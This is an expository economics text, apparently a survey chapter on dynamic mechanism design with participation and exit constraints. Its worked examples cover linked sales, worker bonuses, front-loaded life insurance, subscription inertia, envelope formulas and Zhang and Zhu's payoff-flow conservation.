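Ashlagi and colleagues study a seller with one item per round and a buyer who learns each value as its round begins. His values are independent across rounds, and he must not make a loss in any round. Their method starts with the last round and finds the largest total value the seller can create there for each expected gain she might have promised the buyer. She then uses these totals to account for the cost of each promise when designing the earlier round.

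For two goods with uniform values, the method gives the following contract. A buyer who values the first good below 7/18, or about 0.39, does not buy it and can buy the second for 2/3. A buyer who reports a value b between 7/18 and 5/6 pays b for the first good and can buy the second for 1 − √(2(b − 1/3)). A buyer with a higher value pays 5/6 for the first good and gets the second free. For example, a buyer who pays 0.7 for the first good can buy the second for about 0.14.

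A buyer who reports b pays b now and expects to gain b − 1/3 in the next round. Any report in the middle range therefore gives a buyer with value v an expected total of v − 1/3, so he has no reason to lie. The contract earns the seller 0.571, compared with 0.5 from a price of 0.5 in each round. If she only had to satisfy the forward-looking guarantee, she could sell the first good at 0.5 and charge a fee of 0.5 for the second, for a total of 0.75. Linking the rounds recovers a little over a quarter of the revenue she loses to the stricter guarantee.

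Linking sales across rounds can recover far more revenue when values vary widely. In an example that Ashlagi and colleagues take from Papadimitriou and others, the first value exceeds x with probability 1/x up to a maximum of n, and the second does so up to a maximum of eⁿ. Any single price earns 1 per round on average, so separate sales earn 2. The seller can instead charge the buyer his reported value b for the first item and give him the second free with probability b/(n + 1). The second item is worth n + 1 on average, so this chance is worth b, which offsets the payment and makes him willing to report honestly. Revenue is then at least the average first value, 1 + ln n, which is about 7.9 for n = 1,000 and grows without limit as n rises.

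The optimal contract for more rounds summarises the past in one running number and charges the buyer his full value in every round except possibly the last. A much simpler scheme earns at least half the optimum. It randomises between posting the best price in each round, regardless of the past, and setting the buyer's chance of getting the item from his earlier reports alone. The characterisation extends to several bidders with independent values. However, linking rounds does not always help. With endless rounds and discounting, a contract that depends only on the current and previous reports earns no more than posted prices.

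Liu applies similar reasoning to a worker whom the firm can reward but never charge. His cost changes independently each round and only he knows it, while the firm can see whether he worked. The firm takes no deposit, but it can hold back pay it has promised. Suppose the cost is uniform between 1 and 2 and work is worth 2 to the firm, for three rounds. The optimal contract pays only at the end:

| Rounds worked | Payment at the end |
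|---|---|
| All three | 4.82 |
| Second and third | 2.76 |
| Third only | 1.14 |
| Any other pattern | 0 |

A worker who starts in the first round keeps working even if his cost later reaches 2, because he would forfeit 4.82 by stopping. The firm earns 1.01 on average, compared with 0.75 if it offered a separate wage of 1.5 in each round. With deposits, it could get all three rounds of work at their average cost and earn 1.5. The worker never pays the firm, but he can still finish with a loss. If his costs were 1.7, 2 and 2, they would total 5.7 and he would receive 4.82.

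Limits on charging the agent also complicate the standard method, which sets the payoff of the agent with the worst initial state to zero. In another of Liu's examples, a worker's cost is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal odds in each of two rounds, and the firm wants everyone to work in the second. It has to pay 1.5 for that round, or high-cost workers would refuse. A worker who sat out the first round because of a high cost therefore expects to gain 0.5, and the firm cannot charge him for this in advance. The designer has to find the history after which the participation constraint binds.

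Liu proves that if the lowest cost plus the average cost is at least the highest cost, the optimal contract requires the worker to work without a break from the chosen starting round. If the work is valuable enough to the firm, the contract allows a start only in the first round. When the cost condition fails, the contract still has a trial stage, during which promised pay builds up, followed by a stage of certain work. These results exclude lotteries, which can improve on the menu. The firm also needs the right to withhold the promised pay. Krähmer and Strausz note that German law forbids an employer to keep unpaid wages when a worker resigns, so the payment there would have to be a genuine bonus for finishing.

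In *Computation of Optimal Dynamic Mechanism with Participation Requirements*, Belloni, Chen and Sun model a supplier who pays a fixed cost every round, such as rent and salaries, and has a private production cost that is drawn independently each round. The buyer must cover his production cost in every round but can repay the fixed cost later. With the fixed cost, repeating the best one-round contract is no longer optimal. Under conditions on the distribution of production costs, the buyer orders a full unit if the reported cost is below a threshold and a fixed fraction, possibly zero, if it is above. Both the threshold and the fraction depend on how much future profit she has already promised him.

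Belloni and colleagues also consider a buyer who cannot make promises, so the supplier must cover his fixed cost from his savings. She may then let him run out of money and end the relationship, even though each further round would bring a gain on average. She orders more than she would in a one-round contract, because the prospect of later gains strengthens the supplier's incentives.

### What agents learn by taking part

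The forward-looking guarantee depends on what the agent knows when he decides. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* shows how repetition can make this guarantee harder to satisfy. In each round, a buyer values a good at either 1/2 or 1. The seller knows whether demand is high or low, but the buyer does not. The buyer's value is 1 with probability 2/3 when demand is high and 1/3 when it is low. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 3/2 when it is high.

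A buyer who values the good at 1 thinks that high demand has probability 2/3, so he expects to pay 1. A buyer who values it at 1/2 expects to pay 1/2. Both are just willing to take part, and the seller collects the entire average value of 0.75. But if the buyer sees the price, he learns the level of demand after one round and never comes back if it is high.

Doval and Smolin prove that if the agents' payoffs do not depend directly on the seller's information, the seller does best by using, at each level of demand, the mechanism that would be best if everyone knew that level. Here that is a price of 1/2 when demand is low and 1 when it is high, for an average of about 0.58. When payments are possible, letting the rules depend on the buyer's past reports does not recover the difference. The repeated version assumes an infinitely patient agent and demand that never changes. A designer whose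 own information changes slowly should therefore check whether agents would take part given what they will know after several rounds, as well as what they know at signing.

### Front-loaded life insurance

Life insurance is a test of the bond argument because customers can stop paying premiums whenever they like, while insurers remain bound. Suppose cover costs an insurer 100 in the first year. In the second year it costs 100 if the customer has stayed healthy and 300 if he has fallen ill. The two outcomes are equally likely, and everyone can see which one occurs. A healthy customer will not pay more than 100 in the second year, because a rival would insure him for that. The insurer can still break even while charging everyone 100 in the second year if it collects 200 in the first. The extra 100 works like a non-refundable deposit and protects the customer against a higher premium if he falls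 ill. If he can afford only 40 extra in the first year, the premium after illness has to be 220.

Hendel and Lizzeri (2000), in *The Role of Commitment in Dynamic Contracts*, compared life insurance contracts using data that include all of each contract's future premiums. Every type of contract was front-loaded, so customers pay more than the cost of their cover in the early years and less later. Contracts with more front-loading had a lower present value of premiums over the period of cover, which fits the idea that insurers keep more of their healthy customers on these contracts. They estimate that long-term contracts with level premiums insure customers almost completely against becoming a worse risk. The journal version also links more front-loading to fewer customers dropping their policies.

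The evidence concerns the right to leave more than private information, because the model assumes that the insurer and the customer learn about the customer's health together. *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment* (Karaivanov, 2026) separates the two problems in theory. In Karaivanov's model, an insurance platform holds part of a risk-averse customer's income in escrow. This prepayment improves his insurance, and can make it complete, if the only problem is that he may leave, but it does not help if his income is hidden.

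Many customers nevertheless give up their policies and lose what they prepaid. About one in 14 holders of fixed-term policies stops paying each year, and at that rate roughly three-quarters of 20-year policies would end early. Nobody in the two-year illustration has a reason to do this, so there must be another cause, such as a sudden need for cash. *Narrow Framing and Life Insurance* reports that insurers make money on customers who drop their policies and lose money on those who keep them, and that charges follow the opposite pattern to the one needed to protect against worsening health. It attributes this to buyers who do not fully allow for their future need for cash. Signing looks worthwhile to such a buyer only because he underestimates the chance of losing the prepayment, so a contract can pass the participation test by his own estimate and still leave him worse off on average.

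## Testing for combined deviations: the wrong action followed by exit

A contract can meet a participation guarantee for every honest agent and still fail, because an agent can take an action meant for someone else and leave before it hurts him. A designer who tests the choice of action and the decision to stay separately can miss this combined deviation.

### The two obedience conditions

Zhang and Zhu state their conditions in terms of the on-rent, which is the staying value minus the exit payment available now. The staying value depends on what the agent does this round, so the on-rent does too. Let Z(a) be the on-rent of an agent who takes action a now, obeys in later rounds and leaves when it suits him best. Let a* be the action that the task rule assigns to his true state. If the principal wants everyone to stay, she needs two things in every state and after every history:

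- Z(a*) ≥ 0, so that an obedient agent stays;
- Z(a*) ≥ Z(a) for every other action a on the menu, so that an agent who stays takes the right action.

Zhang and Zhu call the condition on staying OAIC, for obedient incentive compatibility of "off-menu" actions, which are decisions to stay or leave. They call the condition on actions RAIC, where the R stands for "regular". A mechanism that satisfies both is DOIC, or dynamically obedient. As usual, each agent assumes that the others obey.

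Neither condition implies the other. Suppose that in a single final round an agent would earn 1 from his own action, 2 from another agent's action and nothing from leaving. He wants to stay, so OAIC holds, but he takes the wrong action, so RAIC fails. If the other action instead earns him 0.5 and leaving earns him 1.5, his own action is the best one available, so RAIC holds, but he prefers to leave, so OAIC fails.

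Today's exit payment does not depend on today's action, so it cancels out of RAIC. The principal therefore cannot use it to correct today's choice of action. Later exit payments affect that choice because they are part of the staying value.

In states where the principal wants the agent to leave, OAIC reverses and requires Z(a*) ≤ 0. This condition alone is not enough, because if the assigned action has an on-rent of −1 but another action has an on-rent of 0.5, the agent will stay and take the other action. RAIC rules this out by making a* the best action available even to an agent who is supposed to leave. The task rule must therefore assign actions even in states where the agent should not be working. RAIC is stricter than necessary in those states, because the principal only needs every action to have an on-rent of zero or less.

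When the on-rent is exactly zero, Zhang and Zhu assume that the agent does what the principal prefers. If the on-rent is zero throughout the exit region, the principal can have agents there stay or leave without changing any payment, and a mechanism that satisfies RAIC also satisfies OAIC.

### A lie that pays only with an exit

A firm offers two kinds of work over two rounds, a specialist job and an ordinary job. Each contractor is either a specialist or a generalist in both rounds, and the firm cannot tell which. The table gives each contractor's payoffs, including transfers. Leaving gives a payoff of zero.

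| Contractor and job | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total if he stays | Total if he leaves after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist on the specialist job | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Generalist on the ordinary job | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Generalist on the specialist job | 2 | −3 | −1 | 2 |

Suppose specialists have no reason to take the ordinary job. If the firm compares only what contractors earn by staying to the end, the generalist appears to do best by being honest, since he gets 1.5 from the ordinary job and −1 from the specialist job. The firm can also confirm that no honest contractor wants to leave after round 1. But a generalist who takes the specialist job and then leaves gets 2, 0.5 more than he earns honestly. The mechanism therefore violates RAIC, because Z(a) accounts for the best time to leave after the wrong action.

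An exit fee of 0.5 removes the gain. The exit payment can depend on past actions, so the firm can charge the fee only to contractors who took the specialist job. Lying and leaving is then worth 1.5, the same as honesty, and a slightly larger fee makes lying and leaving worth strictly less.

The firm can achieve the same thing by moving 0.5 of the specialist's pay to round 2, so that he earns 1.5 in each round. A generalist who takes the specialist job and leaves then gets 1.5. The two remedies give every contractor the same total, since each takes 0.5 from those who leave after the specialist job and nothing from those who stay. The advantage of late payment is that nobody ever has to pay the firm. Raising the generalist's honest pay by 0.5 would also work, but would cost the firm 0.5 for every generalist it hires.

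Both remedies cost nothing here only because specialists never want to leave. Suppose a specialist's second round is worth either 3 or −1, with even odds, and he learns which before it starts. With free exit he expects 2 + ½·3 = 3.5. Under either remedy he still leaves if the round is worth −1, but he expects only 3.25. If he was barely willing to sign with free exit, the firm has to make up the difference.

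With a fee of 3, even a generalist who had taken the specialist job would be willing to finish it. Lying and leaving would be worth −1, the same as lying and staying. In general, if staying is at least as good as leaving in every state after every history, including histories that began with a lie, the right to leave doesn't make any lie more profitable, so the designer needs to test only lies followed by staying. If the law or the agents' lack of cash keeps fees too small for this, she also has to test lies followed by leaving.

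### Checking one round at a time

Over many rounds, an agent can combine wrong actions with an exit in too many ways for a designer to check each one. Under the *one-shot deviation principle*, the designer only needs to check deviations in a single round. If an agent can never gain, after any history, by deviating once and obeying from then on, he cannot gain from any longer plan either.

The proof works backwards from the last departure in any plan with several. Since a single departure never makes the agent better off, he does at least as well if he drops it. The same is then true of the departure before it, and so on until none remain. With a finite number of rounds, obedience is therefore at least as good as the original plan.

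The principle requires the designer to check every history, including those that honest agents never produce. In the contractor example, she must decide what a generalist who has taken the specialist job should do in round 2. If she intends him to stay, the round 2 check fails, because he gets 0 by leaving and −3 by staying. If she intends him to leave, the round 2 check succeeds but the round 1 check fails, because lying and then leaving is worth 2, while honesty is worth 1.5. She misses the problem only if she checks honest contractors alone, since no honest generalist takes the specialist job.

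Zhang and Zhu's assumptions about states close this gap. In their models, an agent's prospects depend on his current state and on past actions or reports, but not on his earlier states, and any state can follow any other. A generalist who lied in round 1 is then in the same position as an honest specialist who has since lost his skill, so a check on the honest agent also covers the liar. Zhang and Zhu prove for their single-agent model that the designer only needs to consider agents who have been honest so far. If specialists can never become generalists, as in the table, the designer has to check the liar's position separately.

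### Fixed dates and news

All of these checks use the staying value, so an error in it affects them all. Taken literally, Zhang and Zhu's formula for several agents bases this value on the best leaving date the agent could fix today, which leaves out the benefit of waiting for news.

A *stopping rule* is a plan that lets the decision depend on news. Since a fixed date is a simple stopping rule, the best fixed date is never worth more than the best stopping rule. On-rents calculated from fixed dates are therefore either correct or too low.

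The contractor who loses 1 this round and then gains or loses 4 has a staying value of 1, but the fixed-date formula gives −1. If the principal relies on the formula and wants him to leave, she would conclude that an exit payment of zero is enough, but he stays unless she pays him more than 1. If she wants him to stay, she would raise his pay by 1 unnecessarily.

The error is more serious when it hides a profitable lie. The generalist earns 1.5 by being honest. Suppose the specialist job now pays him 1 in round 1 and then either 4 or −4 with even odds, and he learns which before round 2. He expects 1 from any exit date he fixes in advance, so a test based on fixed dates does not detect the profitable lie. But he can take the specialist job, wait for the news and leave if it is bad, which is worth 1 + ½·4 = 3. The principal needs an exit fee of 3 to remove the gain of 1.5, because the generalist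 pays the fee only half the time.

Zhang and Zhu treat a recursive version of the payoff as interchangeable with the fixed-date one. When they sketch the case in which agents decide at the end of each round, they set the value of the best fixed date equal to next round's expected reward plus the expected value of the agent's next decision. That recursion describes a full stopping rule, because the agent makes his next decision after a new state has arrived. The two sides are equal only if a new state would never give him a reason to change his date.

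That is the case whenever the on-rent is zero or more in every state after every history. This covers mechanisms in which everyone stays and those in which agents in the exit region are indifferent. Zhang and Zhu give one condition on the task rule that is both necessary and sufficient for obedience. It applies only to mechanisms with indifferent agents, so the choice of formula does not affect it. When the principal wants some agents to strictly prefer leaving, the designer needs the round-by-round form.

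### Reporting and stopping at the same moment

Zhang and Zhu's earlier paper on a single agent uses the round-by-round form from the start. In that paper, the agent reports and stops at the same moment, so he can lie and stop in the same round. In the model with several agents, an agent's lie must come at least one round before his exit, so the principal can adjust the exit payment to the lie.

Let S and C be what an honest agent gets by stopping and by continuing, and let S′ and C′ be the same amounts after a false report. The single-agent condition for honesty is

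max(S, C) ≥ max(S′, C′).

The test covers an agent who lies and stops at once, and one who lies and continues. Zhang and Zhu also consider an agent who is honest now but plans to lie later. By the one-shot deviation principle, the checks for later rounds cover his plan.

They then replace this inequality with two separate ones, S ≥ S′ and C ≥ C′, and present the pair as equivalent to it. The pair guarantees honesty but is stricter than the original. Suppose an agent would get 5 by continuing honestly, 3 by lying and continuing, 1 by stopping honestly and 2 by lying and stopping. His best option is to continue honestly, so the combined condition holds, even though S is less than S′. A designer who imposes both inequalities may therefore spend money preventing a lie that no agent would tell.

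The single-agent paper also gives two conditions under which the agent stops the first time his state is at or below a cutoff for that round. The gain from waiting one more round must never fall as the state rises, and a higher state today must make higher states tomorrow more likely. The principal can use the payment that depends only on the date to move the cutoff up until everyone stops or down until everyone continues. With a cutoff, she needs to find the point of indifference in only one state per round.

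### Do people plan their exits?

These tests assume that agents look ahead to their own departure and leave when it suits them. Subscriptions offer some evidence on this, because most renew automatically and people can usually cancel in any month. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used data from a payment card network to study cancellations at ten large American subscription services, including entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers.

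Their design relies on banks replacing cards that expire or that customers lose. Subscriptions normally renew automatically, but after a card is replaced, they usually lapse unless the subscriber gives the service the new details. The researchers followed accounts whose card changed 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. Their initial sample had about 870,000 account-service pairs, and about 635,000 remained after they left out each subscription's first month as a possible trial period.

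The services lost an average of 2 per cent of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, and 8 per cent a month in the two months around a card replacement. Total spending on the accounts dipped, but spending on groceries and petrol returned almost exactly to its earlier level, which suggests that people kept using the same account rather than moving their subscriptions to another card while they waited for the new one.

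The drop could mean that people forget about their subscriptions or that cancelling is a nuisance. Einav and colleagues could not separate the two with their data, so they estimated a model of each. In the inattention model, a subscriber reviews his subscription in a given month with an average probability of 0.18, or about once every five and a half months. This probability ranges from about 0.04 to 0.50 across services. Inattention raises the seller's revenue by 87 per cent on average, compared with what it would earn if subscribers reviewed their subscriptions every month. For one service, the average subscription lasts 14.2 months instead of 3.9. In the model with switching costs, the average gain in revenue is 120 per cent.

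Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the larger cause, and some of the switching costs they estimate are implausibly high. Their revenue figures hold prices and the initial pool of subscribers fixed, so they would be smaller if people allowed for their inertia when signing up.

These results cover the decision to leave, not the choice to take an action meant for someone else. Still, they suggest how inertia would change the contractor example. Suppose the generalist takes the specialist job and remembers to leave before round 2 with probability λ. If he forgets, he loses 3, so he expects 2 − 3(1 − λ). This beats the honest payoff of 1.5 only if λ is above 5/6. At λ = 0.18 he expects −0.46. People probably watch a job more closely than a monthly charge, so λ would be higher here, but the plan still works only if he is very likely to remember.

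The same calculation reduces the value of waiting for news. The contractor who loses 1 now and may gain or lose 4 next round has an expected payoff of 2λ − 1 if he stays by default whenever he forgets to decide. He should take part only if λ, the probability that he remembers, is at least 1/2.

Whether he declines depends on how well he predicts his own behavior. Einav and colleagues cannot test this, because both of their models assume that subscribers consider only the current month. They cite a field experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain with a European newspaper, in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically than when it ended by default. Some people evidently expect to forget to cancel, though Einav and colleagues read the result as showing only partial foresight.

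A principal should therefore not count on inertia to prevent lies. An agent who overestimates his own attention will take the specialist job anyway, and the most attentive agents will profit from it. Testing for combined deviations as if every agent leaves on time is safer. To predict how many agents will actually leave, however, the principal should use measured rates of attention. At the average rate in the inattention model, fewer than one in five of the subscribers whom a firm wants to lose would consider cancelling in a given month. If the inertia comes from switching costs instead, they work like an exit fee that the principal does not collect. A switching cost of 0.5 would stop the generalist from lying, but the firm would also have to offer a larger exit payment to anyone it wanted to leave.

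## Setting payments for agents who stay

The tests for combined deviations apply to payments the principal has already chosen. To find payments that will pass them, she can start from the task rule, which specifies the action she wants in each state. Once she has set that rule, the need to keep the agent honest largely determines what the agent pays on average.

In a small example, one agent can take part for two rounds. In each round his reward is s·a, where s is his state and a is his action, and the principal wants him to choose a = s. His state in round 1 is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In round 2 it stays the same with probability one half, and otherwise it is drawn again from the same distribution. The agent could be a streaming subscriber whose plan gives him access to a share a of the catalogue, and whose taste for it lasts into the next month half the time.

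The principal has no costs. An obedient agent's reward of s² averages 1/3 in each round, so obedience creates a surplus of 2/3. If the plans were free, every subscriber would choose a = 1, so the principal needs charges that make a light viewer prefer a small plan. This does not establish whether a = s is the best rule for her.

### The slope of an agent's value

In a single sale, the slope of the buyer's payoff equals his probability of getting the good. A similar argument works over many rounds. Suppose an agent's state in round t rises by a tiny amount and he keeps his actions the same. His reward in that round changes, and so do his later rewards, because some of the change in his state carries over. His transfers stay the same because they depend only on actions. He could adjust his actions to the new state, but they were already the best ones, so a tiny adjustment gains him almost nothing.

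Adding up these effects gives the *dynamic envelope formula*. If Vₜ(s) is the value of taking part from round t on, for an obedient agent in state s who stays to the end, then

V′ₜ(s) = E[ Σₖ₌ₜᵀ Iₜ,ₖ · ∂uₖ/∂sₖ | sₜ = s ].

The term ∂uₖ/∂sₖ is the rate at which the reward in round k rises with that round's state, holding the actions constant. The weight Iₜ,ₖ, called the impulse response, is the rate at which the state in round k changes with the state in round t, holding the random shocks and the actions constant, so Iₜ,ₜ = 1. When each state depends only on the one before it, Iₜ,ₖ is the product of the one-round impulse responses from round t to round k.

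| How the state changes | Impulse response after k rounds |
|---|---|
| It never changes | 1 |
| The agent gets a fresh draw every round | 0 |
| The next state is a fraction r of the current one, plus a shock | rᵏ |
| It stays the same with probability ½, and otherwise he gets a fresh draw | 1 if it has never changed, otherwise 0 (½ᵏ on average) |

In the example, the reward s·a rises with s at the rate a, which is s for an obedient agent. The first round therefore contributes s₁ to the slope of the agent's value. The second round contributes another s₁ if his state carries over, which happens with probability ½, and nothing if he gets a fresh draw. The slope is s₁ + ½·s₁ = 1.5·s₁. Integrating from 0 to s₁ shows that the agent's value is 0.75·s₁² plus whatever the principal leaves to an agent in state 0.

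The designer has to multiply the agent's choice by his response for each possible outcome before averaging. An agent in state 0.8 chooses 0.65 on average in round 2, and multiplying that by the average response of ½ would give 0.325. The correct contribution is 0.4, because his first state affects round 2 only when his state is still 0.8.

Pavan and colleagues prove that the formula holds in every incentive-compatible mechanism, with any number of agents and rounds, if rewards and later states respond smoothly to the current state and the responses are bounded. The proof is difficult because the usual argument fixes the agent's plan and varies his state, but over several rounds the payoff from a fixed plan can jump as his state changes.

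They illustrate this with a buyer whose value v is the same in two periods. He reports it in both, and he gets the good for 0.5 only if his reports agree and are at least 0.5. Reporting 0.8 now and the truth later earns him 0.3 if his value is exactly 0.8 and nothing if it is 0.79 or 0.81, so the payoff from this plan has no derivative with respect to v at 0.8.

Pavan and colleagues solve the problem by asking the agent to report his initial state and, after that, only the shocks. This buyer has no shocks to report, so once he has claimed 0.8 the mechanism treats him as a 0.8-buyer in both periods. The claim is then worth v − 0.5 to him, which changes smoothly with v. Pavan and colleagues can limit the agent to plans in which he reports the shocks honestly, because his best plan, complete honesty, is one of them. In a 2008 draft, they also derive the formula by working backwards from the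 last round, under slightly different assumptions.

The formula contains no transfers, so it determines the agent's expected payoff from the task rule alone, up to a constant. With a single agent, the total he pays over the relationship for any sequence of states is also the same in every incentive-compatible mechanism with that task rule, apart from one constant. The principal can still choose when to collect it. With several agents, the result applies to each agent's payment averaged over what the others might do. Pavan and colleagues prove this under an additional condition, which holds, for example, if the agents' states evolve independently of the actions.

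### How leaving shortens the sum

An agent who leaves earns no more rewards, and his exit payment does not depend on his current state. A small change in his state therefore affects his payoff only through the rounds in which he takes part. In Proposition 6, Zhang and Zhu show that the slope of the agent's value is the same weighted sum, ending with the last round before he leaves.

In the example, an agent who is certain to leave after round 1 has a slope of s₁ instead of 1.5·s₁, so his value rises only as s₁²/2. Suppose the principal wants him to leave in round 2 if his state is below ½. An agent who starts at 0.4 gains nothing in round 2 from having started there, because he leaves if his state carries over, and a fresh draw doesn't depend on his first state. The slope is therefore s₁ for first states below ½ and 1.5·s₁ above. An agent who starts at 1 then earns a rent of 0.6875 instead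 of 0.75, and the average rent falls from 1/4 to 5/24.

Here the agent decides whether to leave after seeing his new state, while in Proposition 6 he fixes his leaving date today. When the decision to leave depends on news, the designer should average over the possible leaving dates, as with the staying value.

In models without exit, the designer computes rents from the task rule and then payments from the rents. When agents can leave, this calculation becomes circular, because rents also depend on when agents leave, which depends on the payments. The designer has to start with the exit pattern she wants, compute payments for it, and then check that agents facing those payments will leave as she assumed.

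### Carrier functions

Zhang and Zhu organise the calculation around *carrier functions*, which add up the slopes. Let qₜ(v, L) be the slope in round t for an obedient agent in state v whose last round is L. The carrier function is

gₜ(s, L) = ∫_b^s qₜ(v, L) dv,

where b is a baseline state that the designer chooses. It measures how much more rent an agent in state s earns than one in state b, if both leave after round L. A similar integral, with the action held constant, covers an agent who takes an action meant for another state. The *maximum carrier* Mₜ(s) is the largest value of gₜ(s, L) over all possible last rounds.

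With a baseline of 0, the example has three carriers:

| Round in which the agent decides | Last round | Carrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | s₁²/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75·s₁² |
| 2 | 2 | s₂²/2 |

The maximum carriers are M₁ = 0.75·s₁² and M₂ = s₂²/2. They contain no transfers or exit payments, so the designer can compute them from the task rule and how states change before setting any payment.

### Payoff-flow conservation

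Zhang and Zhu's Theorem 1 uses the carriers to find payments that make agents take the right actions. They call its principle *payoff-flow conservation*. The theorem covers mechanisms in which the principal wants everyone to stay, and assumes that obedient agents are willing to. It has three conditions:

- **C1** sets the transfers. In each round, an agent's expected reward plus transfer must equal his maximum carrier now minus the maximum carrier he expects next round.
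- **C2** links exit payments to the carriers. What an agent expects from one round, plus the exit payment available at the start of the next, must equal a carrier for the earlier round plus an amount η that depends only on the history.
- **C3** rules out wrong actions. If an agent takes the action meant for another state, the extra rent attached to that state must not exceed what he loses because the action suits him less well.

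The designer can satisfy C1 and C2 by choosing suitable payments. But once she has expressed the transfers and exit payments in terms of the task rule, C3 becomes a restriction on that rule, so C3 is the condition she has to check.

As an equation, C1 is

E[uₜ + ρₜ] = Mₜ(sₜ) − E[Mₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁)].

If we add up the right-hand sides from now to the last round, everything cancels except Mₜ(sₜ), because there is no carrier after the last round. An obedient agent who stays therefore expects exactly his maximum carrier. If that carrier is the one for staying to the end, his value has the slope the envelope formula requires.

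In round 2 of the example, C1 says that s₂² + ρ₂ = s₂²/2. Since an obedient agent's action equals his state, the principal charges him a²/2. In round 1, the agent expects a maximum carrier next round of

½·(s₁²/2) + ½·(1/6) = s₁²/4 + 1/12,

where 1/6 is the average of s²/2 over a fresh draw. C1 then says that

s₁² + ρ₁ = 0.75·s₁² − s₁²/4 − 1/12 = s₁²/2 − 1/12.

The principal charges a²/2 for the chosen plan in each round, plus a fixed fee of 1/12 in round 1.

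These charges make a = s the best choice. In either round, the agent gets s·a − a²/2 apart from the fee, which is largest at a = s. If he misses that action by d, he loses d²/2. His choice in round 1 affects neither his next state nor the later charges, so he cannot gain by combining wrong actions. He cannot gain by leaving either if he gets nothing for it, because round 2 is worth s₂²/2 to him, which is never negative. An agent who starts in state s₁ expects

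(s₁²/2 − 1/12) + (s₁²/4 + 1/12) = 0.75·s₁²,

as the envelope formula predicted with nothing left to an agent in state 0. On average, the surplus divides as follows:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's revenue | 1/4 | 1/6 | 5/12 |
| Agent's gain | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Surplus | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

C2 also holds if the principal pays nothing on exit. The agent expects s₁²/2 − 1/12 from round 1, and his carrier for a single round is s₁²/2, so η is −1/12 at the start of round 2.

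With several agents, C1 restricts only the average of an agent's transfer over what the others might do. Suppose that in a final round a second agent's action b costs the first agent b/2, and that b averages ½. C1 then requires the principal to charge the first agent a²/2 − 1/4 on average. She can charge that amount whatever b is, or wait until she has seen b and charge a²/2 − b/2. A risk-neutral agent with a correct conjecture is indifferent between the two. The second charge also protects him if his conjecture is wrong, for example if the other agent has left and b is 0.

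### Choosing the baseline

The designer should use the state in which agents earn the least rent as her baseline. This state is 0 for the subscriber, but for a contractor whose state is his cost, it is the highest cost. Suppose a contractor's cost follows the same process as the subscriber's taste, and the firm wants him to do one job in each round whatever his cost. His reward at cost s is −s, so the slope is −1 if he works for one round and −1.5 if he works for two.

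With a baseline of 1, the carriers in round 1 are 1 − s₁ for one round of work and 1.5·(1 − s₁) for two. The carrier for two rounds is larger, as it should be, and C1 gives pay of 3/4 in round 1 and 1 in round 2. A contractor with a first cost of 1 loses 1/4 in round 1 and expects to gain 1/4 in round 2, so he breaks even on average.

With a baseline of 0, the carriers are −s₁ for one round and −1.5·s₁ for two. The one-round carrier is now the larger, although the contractor will stay for two rounds. C1 then requires pay of s₁/2 + 1/4 in round 1. The firm cannot pay this, because every contractor does the same job and the amount depends on the contractor's cost s₁, which the firm cannot see.

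### What the fixed fee buys

The agent pays the fee of 1/12 in advance for his later information, just as he pays 0.5 at signing in the single sale. He has a 1/2 chance of getting a fresh draw in round 2, and that draw is worth 1/6 to him on average after he has paid for his plan. The fee is the product of these two numbers.

Eső and Szentes (2017), in *Dynamic contracting*, prove a general result for a single agent. For any rule the principal can implement, the agent's rent and the principal's highest revenue are the same as if the principal could see every shock that arrives after signing. The two problems are not equivalent, because a principal who could see the shocks could implement more rules. The result can also fail when the agent has only a few possible states.

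In the example, the principal would still earn 5/12 from the rule a = s if she could see whether the agent had received a fresh draw and what it was. If the agent signed before learning even his first state, she could add 1/4 to the fee and collect the whole surplus of 2/3. How much his first state is worth to him depends on how long it lasts. The charge of a²/2 for the plan stays the same whatever the chance that the state carries over, but the fee and the division of the surplus change:

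| Chance that the state carries over | Fee in round 1 | Agent's average gain | Principal's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| ½ | 1/12 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The surplus is 2/3 in every row. The more the agent learns about the second state from the first, the more rent he has and the less the principal can sell him in advance.

The agent's right to leave limits when the principal can collect the fee. If she waits until round 2 and charges a²/2 + 1/12 then, an agent who never left would get the same expected payoff as if she had collected the fee earlier. But if he can leave free of charge, he does so whenever s₂²/2 is less than 1/12, which means his state is below about 0.41. The principal's revenue falls from 0.417 to about 0.371 because she loses both the fee and the payments for plans from everyone who leaves.

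The fee also conflicts with the stricter participation guarantees, because an agent whose state is close to 0 in both rounds loses nearly 1/12 overall. If the principal promises that nobody will finish with a loss, she has to give up the fee, and her revenue falls to 1/3. She cannot recover the lost revenue by rearranging the payments, because the task rule determines the total payment for each sequence of states up to one constant, and an agent whose state is 0 in both rounds has no reward from which to pay.

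### Checking the task rule

The envelope formula gives payments for any task rule, including rules that no payments can make agents follow. Suppose that in a single round the principal wants a = 1 − s, so that the lightest viewers get the largest plans. The slope of the agent's value is then 1 − s, and under C1 the principal pays the agent (1 − a)²/2. An agent in state ½ gets 0.375 if he obeys, but would get 0.5 from either a = 0 or a = 1. In every state, the assigned action is the agent's worst option.

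C3 detects the problem. Let ŝ be another state and â the action meant for it. With a single round and a reward of s·a, C3 says that

g(ŝ) − g(s) ≤ (ŝ − s)·â.

This is the honesty inequality from the single sale, with the carrier in place of the buyer's payoff. For the rule a = s, the right side exceeds the left by (ŝ − s)²/2, which is what the agent loses by taking the wrong action. For a = 1 − s, the right side is smaller than the left by the same amount.

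With more rounds, C3 has to cover every date on which the agent might leave, and Zhang and Zhu use a strict version. The left side is the largest difference in carriers, and the right side is the smallest loss from the ill-fitting action after subtracting η, each taken over all possible last rounds. The two sides may therefore refer to different last rounds.

The two-round example with a = s fails this test although obedience is best. Consider an agent in state 0.6 who takes the action meant for 0.5, when exit is free:

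| Last round | Difference in carriers | Loss from the wrong action, less η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.055 | 0.033 |
| 2 | −0.0825 | −0.0775 |

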